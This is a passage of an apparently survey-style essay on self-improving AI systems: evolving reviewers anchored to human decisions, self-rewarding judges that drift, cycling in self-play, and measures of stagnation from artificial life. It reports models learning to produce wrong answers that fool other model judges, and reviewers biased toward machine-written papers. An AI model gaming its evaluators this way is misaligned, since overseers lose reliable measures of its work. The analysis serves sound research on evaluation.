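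The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses this difference. It evolves the reviewer along with the writer and uses the human decisions to decide which reviewer to trust. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Every version in the archive contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three. The scoring code around them is fixed. A run goes as follows:

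1. The system freezes one reviewer, which grades every writer until the next checkpoint. The period between checkpoints is an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it looks for better versions with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search. It also tests new reviewers on the anchor, a fixed set of papers with known human decisions.
3. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with the new ones using only their results on the anchor. If a new one does better, it takes over for the next epoch. A tie leaves the old one in place.
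4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the versions themselves, the papers they wrote and any scores from tests that didn't involve the reviewer.
5. It regrades an old version only if the search returns to it.

Erasing the scores keeps a writer that a lenient reviewer scored at 80% from outranking one that a strict reviewer scored at 50%. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of versions hardly changed after a reviewer was replaced, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search. The reviewers' final accuracy on the anchor was about the same with and without erasure, though the estimates are rough. Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if the system regraded everything at each checkpoint, the number of regrades would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the run.

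The comparison at a checkpoint uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer got S papers right and F wrong, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. The estimate is about 80% for a reviewer who got 45 out of 50 right, but only 64% for one who got 9 out of 10 right, although both were right 90% of the time. This makes it harder for a new reviewer to take over after a few lucky results.

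The system can still replace a reviewer with a slightly worse one. Let Q be a reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new reviewer has the highest estimated accuracy, so its estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's. The best candidate's estimate can be too low by up to η and the new reviewer's too high by up to η, so the new reviewer's true accuracy can be up to 2η below the best candidate's. If η is 3 points, for example, a reviewer with a true accuracy of 80% might be estimated at 77% and replaced by one with a true accuracy of 74.5% that is estimated at 77.5%.

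These losses don't have to build up over many replacements, because a displaced reviewer stays in the archive and can be reinstated later. That seems to have happened on DeepSWE, where the system made 11 replacements using only 8 different reviewers. But the guarantee covers only accuracy on the anchor. If the human decisions are biased, the system can follow the anchor perfectly and still end up with a biased reviewer.

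### What the changing evaluator achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a search that kept its evaluator fixed. For coding, both searches had the benchmark's own tests, and this system also evolved a code reviewer. For mathematical proofs, this system evolved a grader and checked that grader against human grades on Olympiad problems. The DeepSWE runs used GPT-6 Astra, and the others in the table used GPT-5.5. In the token counts, one output token counts as five input tokens.

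| Task and version | Measure | Changing evaluator | Fixed evaluator | Search tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 28 held-out tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% | 587 against 429 |
| Polyglot | 166 held-out tasks | 71.7% | 69.9% | 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer |
| Papers, best all-round version | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 38.8% | 21.8% | 44.6 against 42.5 |
| Papers, best writer | Same | 40.5% | 21.8% | 221.8 against 42.5 |
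| Proofs, best all-round version | Mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 37.9 against 21.5 |
| Proofs, best prover | Same | 4.33 | 3.73 | 88.0 against 21.5 |

The coding gains are small, at 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE and about three tasks out of 166 on Polyglot. Iacob and colleagues ran each of these searches only once, so either gain could be luck. The fixed search's plateau on DeepSWE, where the new system kept improving, could be luck too.

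It is also doubtful that the reviewer caused the DeepSWE gain. The reviewers in place before the winning coder appeared had accepted nearly every patch, including the ones that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. Only the last reviewer could distinguish good patches from bad to some extent, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones, and it appeared after the winning coder. Work on the reviewer could still have improved the coder, because most of the accepted edits changed code that the two shared.

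The paper-writing result is larger but harder to interpret. One of the panel's four model reviewers came from the new system itself and another from the fixed search. Of the two reviewers that neither search had produced, one accepted 43% of the new system's papers and 12% of the fixed search's, while the other accepted 2% and 1%. No person read the papers, so it is unknown whether the new system's were better science.

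For proofs, the evolved prover's lead depends partly on its own grader. Without that grader on the panel, it scored 4.03, which beat the fixed search's 3.60 but not the 4.08 of an existing hand-designed prover.

One experiment did repeat each search five times. Agents wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers then tested the agents on teaching it to jump. The new system added obstacles to the tasks as the search went on but did not change the evaluator. All five of its runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five ordinary runs, and they used about 11% more tokens. This is modest evidence that changing the test during a run can help, but it is not evidence about learned reviewers.

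### Judges with no anchor

A self-rewarding model writes several answers to each question, grades them itself and trains on the difference between the high-graded and low-graded answers. This method is attractive because it needs no human labels, but nothing outside the model can correct a mistaken grade.

Zhou ran two rounds of this kind of training on school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model. The model had to answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked every answer against a key that wasn't used in training. The share of answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The training method itself was not at fault, because when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the approval rate didn't rise and accuracy improved by about three points.

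The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models too. A Qwen judge more than three times as large accepted 77% of them. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made things worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three at once.

This kind of drift is not inevitable. The approval rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right has little room to drift. When Zhou let the models reason fully, the difference was only 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, two of five runs did not drift.

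A simple change to the judge prevented most of the damage. When the judge had to write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming task, the change made the weakest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Self-rewarding training can also stop working. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers become more alike as training goes on, until the difference is too small to learn from. Some newer methods, often called meta-rewarding, also train the model to judge its own judgments. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is yet as reliable as running code. This is not surprising, since judging the judgments adds no new information about which answers are correct.

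An outside reference can help even if the system uses it only once. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge on labelled answers from four models, then froze it and used it to train a fifth. Because the judge did not change, the fifth model never gained influence over its own grades. The judge's confidence stayed close to the true accuracy as the model's answers changed, and the average reward it gave never exceeded that accuracy.

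### Can an evaluator become better than its anchor?

In one sense it can. Suppose 10% of the human decisions in an anchor are random mistakes. A reviewer that learned only the real pattern would be more accurate than those decisions but would agree with only 90% of them. The system would replace it with any reviewer that agreed with 92% by reproducing some of the mistakes. Selection on the anchor can't detect this kind of improvement, and may even work against it.

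Iacob and colleagues tried to go further by adding a second objective. Their fixed search had produced a reviewer that accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the new system, each time a reviewer lost its place, the machine-written papers it had accepted went into a pool, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. With this pool, a reviewer's score was

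½ × good papers accepted + ¼ × bad papers rejected + ¼ × pool papers rejected,

where each term is a share. Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of good papers and rejects 88% of bad ones but only 20% of the pool. It scores 0.67. A stricter one that accepts 60%, and rejects 95% and 90%, scores 0.76 and wins, although its accuracy on the human decisions is 77.5% instead of 84%.

The real search similarly traded some accuracy for less bias. The reviewer it selected accepted 32% of the human papers in the test set and about 30% of the machine-written ones, so the bias was mostly gone. Its accuracy on the human decisions was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the one from the fixed search. It was also too strict with the human papers, half of which were labeled as deserving acceptance.

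I would count this as fixing one known fault, not as evidence that the reviewer had become a better judge of science. The pool labels as bad every machine-written paper that an earlier reviewer accepted. That may be a reasonable guess today, but it would become wrong as the writers improved, and the system has no way to detect this.

The more dependable way to test a system that has outgrown an anchor is to add new human judgments to the anchor, especially judgments of the system's current outputs. Lu makes the related point that data used to select a judge's successors can't also be used to certify the judge. Certification requires fresh labels and some allowance for the difference between the test and real use.

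Extra labels seem to bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained learned graders on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, then measured how much true quality could rise before selecting harder on the graders' scores stopped helping. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Exact proportionality would mean that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raised the best gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, and would mean the gain roughly doubled. But these comparisons covered a fixed kind of answer, and labels aimed at a grader's latest mistakes might help more. Chen and colleagues note that no one has established how little outside information a self-improving system needs to keep from degrading.

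## Recognising a system that goes in circles

An evaluator that changes during a run can send a system back to where it started. Suppose one reviewer gives higher scores to long papers and its replacement gives higher scores to short ones. A writer can raise its score by shortening its papers for the new reviewer, and raise it again by lengthening them if a reviewer like the old one returns, but its papers will then be much like the first ones.

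Cycling of this kind is impossible if the score is fixed and exact and the system accepts only strict gains. If it accepts versions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then

s(A₁) < s(A₂) < s(A₃) < …

and a version that came back would need a score higher than its own. An old feature can still return as part of a version that is better overall. The gains have to be strict because a system that also accepts ties can switch forever between two equally good versions.

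A system can cycle only if its score is noisy, its evaluator changes, its success is measured against opponents, or it always continues from the newest version, whatever that version's score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob et al.) limits the risk from a changing evaluator by freezing each evaluator for an epoch and replacing it only if another does better on a fixed set of labelled examples.

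How much cycling a noisy score causes depends on how the loop compares versions. Suppose two versions of a bug-repairing agent each solve 40% of bugs, and the loop keeps proposing whichever one it isn't using. If both take a fresh test of 100 bugs each time, the proposed version scores higher about 47% of the time, so 100 proposals lead to about 47 switches. If the loop instead compares the proposed version's new score with the current version's recorded one, each switch raises the score that the next proposal must beat, and 100 proposals lead to about four switches. But the recorded score comes to overstate the current version's ability, so the loop may reject real improvements.

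### When every version beats the last

Opponents can cause cycling even when luck plays no part. For example, a system might build a rock, paper, scissors program in which each version always plays the one move that beats the previous version. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. The cycle continues, and version 10 also plays rock.

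Each of the nine new versions beats its predecessor every time, yet version 10 is identical to version 1, which always plays rock. Version 10 beats the three earlier versions that play scissors, loses to the three that play paper and draws with the three that play rock. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play, in which a program trains against its own latest version, assumes that beating the last version means beating all the earlier ones. That assumption works well enough in chess and Go but fails in rock-paper-scissors.

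Most games involve some real progress and some circling. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can be split into a transitive part, which a rating for each player explains, and a cyclic part, which ratings can't explain. To do this for n saved versions, let Aᵢⱼ be version i's win rate against version j, minus 50 percentage points. Then

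fᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

transitive part: Tᵢⱼ = fᵢ − fⱼ

cyclic part: Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ

The rating fᵢ is version i's average margin against the whole group, counting a match against itself as zero. In the cyclic part, each version's margins add up to zero, so any advantage over some opponents comes with an equal disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same idea to training language models on preferences, proves that this split is unique for a given group.

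In this invented run of four versions, the ratings come out at −15, 3, 5 and 7:

| Match | Win rate | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 68% | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| 3 against 1 | 70% | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 4 against 1 | 72% | +22 | +22 | 0 |
| 3 against 2 | 64% | +14 | +2 | +12 |
| 4 against 3 | 64% | +14 | +2 | +12 |
| 4 against 2 | 42% | −8 | +4 | −12 |

The matches against the previous version, taken alone, show three clear wins. The last two winning margins add up to 28 points, but version 4 is rated only 4 points above version 2 and loses to it head to head. Nearly all the real progress came from the first change.

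A cyclic part can appear even when no versions beat each other in a circle, because win rates can't go above 100%. If version 2 beats version 1 in 75% of games and version 3 beats version 2 in 75%, the Elo system used for chess ratings predicts that version 3 will beat version 1 in 90%. That is 40 points above 50%, but the two smaller margins of 25 points add up to 50. Balduzzi and colleagues also give a version of the calculation that uses the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. On that scale the margins add up exactly and the false cyclic part disappears.

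### Why one rating can mislead

In the table, version 4 has the highest rating, so a system that kept only the top-rated version would discard a version that beats version 4. The ratings also depend on which versions are in the group. If the archive held two extra copies of version 3, version 4's lead over version 2 would grow from 4 points to 12, because version 4 does well against version 3, while version 2 does badly against it. Two extra copies of version 2 would eliminate the lead. Self-modifying systems often save near-copies, which can easily shift the ratings in this way by accident.

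*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging as a remedy. The method finds a mixture of versions that no single version beats on average, then scores every version against that mixture. In the example, the mixture is 39% version 2, 22% version 3 and 39% version 4. Those three versions score exactly even against it, while version 1 is 20 points behind. These scores better describe the run, which made one real improvement and then cycled among three versions. Adding copies of version 3 would split its 22% among them and leave every score unchanged.

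In a real experiment, the top-ranked agent also depended on how wins were counted. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Among 50 agents that all played each other, the one that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. It had beaten some opponents by large margins, while others had narrowly beaten more opponents.

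Among the top 20 agents, 15% of the possible groups of three formed a circle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If luck decided every match between three equally good players, they would form a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. Each pair in the experiment played at least 500 games, so luck can't easily explain circles in which every win was clear, but it could explain some of those in which the agents were nearly level.

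### How cycles vary with skill

Researchers who evolve competing populations met this problem long before language models. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing current individuals against opponents from earlier generations. If a pursuer can catch current evaders but not those from fifty generations ago, it may have lost an ability that its ancestors had. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew made old opponents part of selection with a "hall of fame", which stores the best individual from each generation and tests new individuals against a sample of them. A strategy that can no longer beat an old champion therefore scores worse.

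How many old opponents a system needs depends partly on how good it already is. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine games, with about 1,000 players in most of them. They varied the players' strength by changing how far ahead each one searched, and included some players that tried to lose. To measure cycling, they found the Nash mixture for all the players, grouped its members together, and repeated the process with the remaining players. In the four-version example, versions 2, 3 and 4 would form the first group and version 1 the second. A large group means that many styles of play are about equally good overall but counter one another.

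The groups were largest at middling levels of skill and shrank towards both the top and the bottom, which explains the spinning top in the title. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in the records of more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. This is useful support because the games came from an online platform for human players, not from programs the researchers had designed.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long games contain enormous cycles. Suppose both players can use their early moves to send each other a number without deciding the game. Each player sends the number of the strategy it is using, reads its opponent's number and looks up the pair in a shared list of who should win. Both then play to produce that result. The list can contain any pattern of wins, including one giant cycle, and by this argument Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible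 person would play this way, but a training program accepts any strategy that meets its goal, so Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to cause more trouble for programs than for people.

They then tested how large a population has to be to avoid getting stuck. Starting with the weakest players, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the whole population on average. Small populations went in circles. Once the population passed a certain size, which varied from game to game, it reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. No population size helped in an artificial game with no transitive part, and a population of one was enough in a game with no cyclic part.

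AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a league of past and present agents. Some of them, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the league as a way to cover the styles of play that counter one another at the current level of skill. They also suggest that a program with a good starting point, such as one learned by imitating people, begins above the widest part of the top and has less need for such a league. The same could be true of agents built on strong foundation models, though their evidence comes only from games.

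In some games, cycles don't shrink near the top. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their coins among several areas, and whoever puts more in an area wins it. The best strategy is to be unpredictable, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups kept growing with skill. Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods on this game. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent, but slightly outperformed two of the other three methods when they counted every agent it had produced. Evidently, some of what it had learned was still in earlier agents but missing from the final one.

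### Language models that write their own opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how old opponents affect programs written by a language model. The programs played Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The machine treats code and data alike, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash. The last warrior running wins.

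In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and altered warriors to find one that did well against the champions of the last K rounds. The search used MAP-Elites, with a grid based on how many processes a warrior started and how much memory it touched. Kumar and colleagues ran the system from 96 different starting warriors and counted every group of three champions that beat each other in a circle. They found 77% fewer circles with K = 10, when a new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions, than with K = 1, when it faced only the previous one.

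They also tested each champion against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in this search. The share of these warriors that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1. So a run can contain many circles and still make progress. Because of the circles, wins over recent versions are a poor measure of that progress, and in this case the outside opponents were a better one.

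Training against a single fixed opponent avoids cycling but can produce narrow specialists. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, these specialists beat or tied 96% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28%. Warriors evolved against a changing set of opponents developed more general strategies.

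Language models can also compete by setting each other problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the challenger, earns reward for questions that another copy, the solver, gets right about half the time. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds with a small Qwen model. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. *SPADE* (2026) notes that the original R-Zero paper had reported a plateau after a few rounds.

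Li and colleagues blame repeated questions. R-Zero penalises a challenger for asking similar questions within one batch, but not for repeating questions from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that another model, GPT-4o, classified as equivalent to old ones rose from 71% to 84%. Many also differed only on the surface. For instance, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same steps as one about cars and wheels.

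The fix was to store all past questions and penalise new ones that needed similar solutions. A model turns each question into a short program, so the comparison ignores the story around the numbers. The share of repeats then fell from 59% to 53%, and the average score kept rising, to 52.6 in the fifth round. With neither the penalty nor the accompanying practice on old questions, the average score reached 49.6.

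This is good evidence that memory helped, but weaker evidence of cycling. Li and colleagues describe the challenger as cycling between kinds of question, but a high repeat rate could also mean that it had settled on a few kinds. In a cycle, a kind of question would disappear for a while and then return. The solver also learned from its own majority answers instead of an answer key, so wrong labels may have contributed to the decline.

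Self-play can also hide real progress. Li and colleagues tested the solvers from every round of their improved system on 200 questions from each round. The score on new questions stayed between 47% and 51%, because the challenger is meant to produce questions that the current solver gets right half the time. On the first round's questions, however, the score rose from 47.5% for the original model to 60.5% for the last solver.

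### A reviewer that swung from strict to lenient

Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, left a clear record of overcorrection. One of its tasks was to predict whether conference reviewers had accepted a paper. During a run, the system built itself a memory in which it stored results and plans for the next version. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, print entries about these three generations:

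| Generation | Accuracy | All papers accepted | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 42% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | about 96% | about 92% |

"Good" papers are those the conference accepted. The figures for the first two generations are consistent with a test set that was half good and half bad, and the last two entries for generation 66 follow from that split.

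The system's notes describe generation 55 as too harsh and generation 64 as the best balanced, and propose combining generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. The next changes went much too far, and generation 66 accepted almost every paper. Three minutes after recording that result, the system wrote a new prompt to correct it, with explicit grounds for rejection and an instruction to reject borderline papers. This reversed the direction of the change without restoring the old prompt. The system aimed for 62–64% accuracy, about what generation 55 had already achieved.

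The last two columns suggest why this happened. The gap between them measures how well the reviewer tells good papers from bad, and it was 26 points in generation 55 and 22 in generation 64. On a test of 100 papers, that difference could be luck. The edits between those generations had mostly made the reviewer more lenient, without making it better at judging papers. When edits mainly move a threshold, each one fixes one kind of error and causes more of the other, so there are always errors that moving the threshold back would fix. In a safer design, the reviewer would grade each paper, and the pass mark would be set separately by counting errors on papers with known decisions.

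One swing and a planned return don't prove that the run was cycling, and the system could still go back to generation 64 because it kept an archive. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant without an archive, which always continued from its newest version and made little progress on either task. They don't report whether this variant went in circles, but nothing in its design would have prevented that.

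### How to check a run

The first step is to save every version and play all of them against each other. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained simulated badminton players, displays the results as a grid of win rates. Its later versions usually beat earlier ones, with exceptions that a single average would have hidden. If a run is making progress, each version should beat nearly all of its ancestors, whereas in a cycling run, new versions will beat recent ones and lose to some older ones. A large grid will contain a few upsets by luck, so evaluators should replay any surprising loss with new games.

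A full grid for 80 versions has 3,160 pairs, so it may be necessary to test only a sample of versions, ideally chosen at irregular intervals. In the rock, paper, scissors program, for example, every third version makes the same move, so a sample of those would show only draws. Systems without opponents can use a similar grid that tests every version on batches of tasks from different stages of the run, as Li and colleagues did.

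The next step is to keep old opponents in the test that selects new versions. Two recent systems in which language models write game-playing programs do this. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) adds each new champion to the opponents and gives more weight to whichever opponent the champion handles worst. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all past champions permanently and moves on to a harder opponent when the current one is nearly beaten or progress stalls. Scores fall when the opponents get harder, so a drop at that point doesn't mean the program has become worse.

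Old opponents still come from the same run, so the system also needs to be tested against a fixed set of outside opponents that were not used in training. Ananda Kumar's results show how much the two kinds of test can disagree. One training recipe reserved at least 40% of its games for fixed opponents rather than past versions of the agent. Two language models that had no part in the training scored only 7.3% against this recipe's agents, compared with 14.8% against agents from an otherwise identical recipe. But in a playoff among the 20 best trained agents, the same recipe's three entrants finished 16th, 17th and 20th. Each recipe was run with only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ren and colleagues warn that a fixed set of opponents can also mislead, and a mix of very different outsiders is probably safer than several similar ones.

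A final sign of cycling is an edit that undoes an earlier one. Comparing code will catch a literal reversal, but it would have missed the new prompt in the Hyperagents log. In Core War, too, champions from different runs became more alike in behaviour while their code stayed just as varied. It therefore helps to record a few facts about what each version does, such as the share of papers it accepts or the average size of its patches, and to plot them over the run. For a coding agent, the list of bugs each version fixes is especially informative. If version 10 fixes almost the same bugs as version 8 and fails on the ones version 9 had gained, the system has probably gone back, even if its score rose at each step.

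## Recognising a system that has stopped finding anything new

A system that isn't cycling can still stagnate if it keeps producing versions that differ from all the earlier ones only in ways that don't matter. A flat score is the obvious warning, but a score can also go flat because the test is too easy or too noisy to register gains. Researchers in artificial life study populations of programs that copy themselves and compete. Nothing outside such a population defines progress, so these researchers had to recognise stagnation without a score.

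### What Tierra and Avida produced

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory filled with descendants of a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Every copy got a share of processor time, and random errors occasionally altered instructions. When memory filled up, the system deleted old and error-prone programs. Ray set no goal, so a program could become common only by leaving more copies than its rivals.

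Parasites appeared within a few million executed instructions. One arose when a single-bit change turned the label on the copying routine into the label that marks the program's end. The altered program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run a neighbour's copying routine. Hosts evolved resistance, and then a parasite evolved that overcame it. Hyper-parasites evolved next, and they took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, and some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded the groups.

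Ray called this open-ended evolution, but little changed during most of his longest runs. When the rules favoured neither short nor long programs, program lengths stayed near 80 instructions until the system had executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Lengths then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million executed instructions. Two communities that moved towards still longer programs died out soon afterwards, probably because each copy picked up too many errors.

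In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish found that the jump in program length was not progress. He grouped programs from a run of six billion instructions by how they behaved in pairwise contests, then counted the positions in each program where changing the instruction could alter that behaviour. The 80-instruction ancestor had 62 such positions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run had 28. Standish allows that real complexity might take longer to build up. The same kind of count could be applied to an agent whose harness keeps growing, by removing each part in turn and checking whether any result changes.

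Avida, a later system built on similar lines, does have an outside goal. Its programs earn extra processor time by carrying out logic operations, which *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* describes as a way to keep evolution from stagnating. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine operations, with the largest reward for EQU, which reports where two strings of bits agree. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tried about 75% more variants. When the researchers left out the rewards for any one or two of the simpler operations, 34% of the populations still evolved EQU. This suggests that the programs needed rewards for simpler operations along the way, but didn't depend on any particular one.

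Some of those stepping stones were harmful when they appeared. In one population, a mutation that cut a program's fitness by more than half came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The same was true in three of the 23 successful populations. There is no such evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine's two lower-scoring ancestors, because nobody tested whether their descendants needed them.

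Avida also has a ceiling, because a program that performs all nine logic operations gets no further reward for logic and can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that when Avida's programs evolve in a single niche, their complexity rises and then levels off at the maximum the niche can support.

### Counting what lasts

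Counting new programs would not have revealed any of this. With a high enough mutation rate, almost every program is new and almost none is any use. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, therefore counted how long each new thing survives. They first choose a kind of component to follow, such as a complete program or a family of animals. Each component i gets a counter aᵢ, which goes up by one for every time step it exists. From the components present at time t, they calculate

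diversity: D = number of components

mean activity: Ā = (1/D) Σ aᵢ

new activity: A_new = (1/D) Σ aᵢ, counting only components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ ≤ a₁

The band from a₀ to a₁ is meant to identify components that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful. Suppose four components have ages 5, 12, 40 and 200, and the band runs from 10 to 15. Diversity is 4 and mean activity is 64.25. Only the component aged 12 falls in the band, so new activity is 12/4, or 3. If the band stays empty for a long time, no new component has recently lasted long enough to suggest that it is useful.

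A useless component can also last a long time by luck, and researchers use a control run called a neutral shadow to measure how often this happens. Whenever a program is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduces, and whenever a program dies, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies. Mutations happen at the same rate in both runs. The shadow's members don't do anything, so they survive only by luck. The researchers compare the spread of ages in the two runs and place the band around the age at which the real run begins to have the larger share, which was about 210,000 time steps in one run. They also subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's.

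The statistics sort long runs into a few types. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Bedau added the second row of this table later.

| Type of run | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| Survival without novelty | Bounded | Zero | Keeps growing | Ecolab, a model ecology, with too few mutations |
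| Bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates |
| Unbounded adaptation | Keeps growing | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, how often agents interact and the resources agents need to stay alive, but its diversity never kept growing. They found that diversity did keep growing in the fossil record, using one set of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 marine animal families. According to Standish, Tierra also failed to reach the top type.

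*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) reports a test of a model called Bugs, which reached a ceiling. Its agents live on three-by-three patches of food. All the agents on a patch move round the same loop of squares, with room for one agent per square. Longer loops support more agents and so spread, but no loop can be longer than the patch's nine squares. At least three major innovations came in the first fifth of the run. After that, the population changed at random among equally good strategies. It had not run out of new strategies to try, since the agents' rules allowed about 10³².

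### Doubts about the comparison

The fossil record is an awkward standard. It has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assume that a family had to be well adapted to leave fossils at all. Recent rocks are also easier to sample than old ones, which makes diversity seem to rise. Standish adds that the breakup of continents can raise diversity, which has nothing to do with evolution's creativity. The number of species an area supports grows roughly as the area to the power 0.3, so splitting one supercontinent into six equal, isolated continents would multiply diversity by 6 × (1/6)^0.3, or about 3.5. He thinks this could explain a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian.

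The definition of "unbounded" also requires diversity to grow at least in proportion to time, so a system whose diversity grew as the square root of time would count as bounded even though its diversity never stopped growing. We also can't tell from a finite run what happens in the limit. Bedau and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the components in advance, so the counters may miss a new kind of component. But they expect a major innovation to show up at other levels too.

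In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that an artificial system had finally passed the test. The statistics classified Geb, a world of simple creatures with evolving neural networks, as unbounded. He sensibly took this as a reason to look for weaknesses in the test. Later researchers have tended to use several measures together. *The MODES Toolbox*, for example, filters out organisms whose lineages soon die out, then separately measures a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. It is still difficult to devise models whose open-ended evolution continues, according to *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024).

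### Letting the tasks grow with the system

Bedau and colleagues suspected that living things keep evolving because they create niches for one another, as a tree does for the insects that eat it. Giving the agents in Bugs more food and space made little difference, because the patches were all identical and the agents still had nothing to learn beyond a loop of nine squares. The main remedy for stagnation is therefore to let the tasks change as the system gets better at them.

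Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a system of this kind, which they described in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer*, or POET. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, and it invents the courses as well. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The system starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and repeats these steps:

1. Every walker trains on its own course.
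2. From time to time, the system makes altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well, with wider gaps, higher stumps, taller steps or rougher ground.
3. It throws out new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
4. It tries existing walkers on each new course and starts training there with a copy of the best one.
5. It also tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
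6. When there are too many active courses, it retires the oldest.

Without the transfers in the fifth step, the system did not solve its hardest kind of course. Training a new walker directly on one of those courses also failed. In one transfer, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with a knee near the floor, which worked well enough that further training didn't change it. A copy went to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it beat the one that had stayed there.

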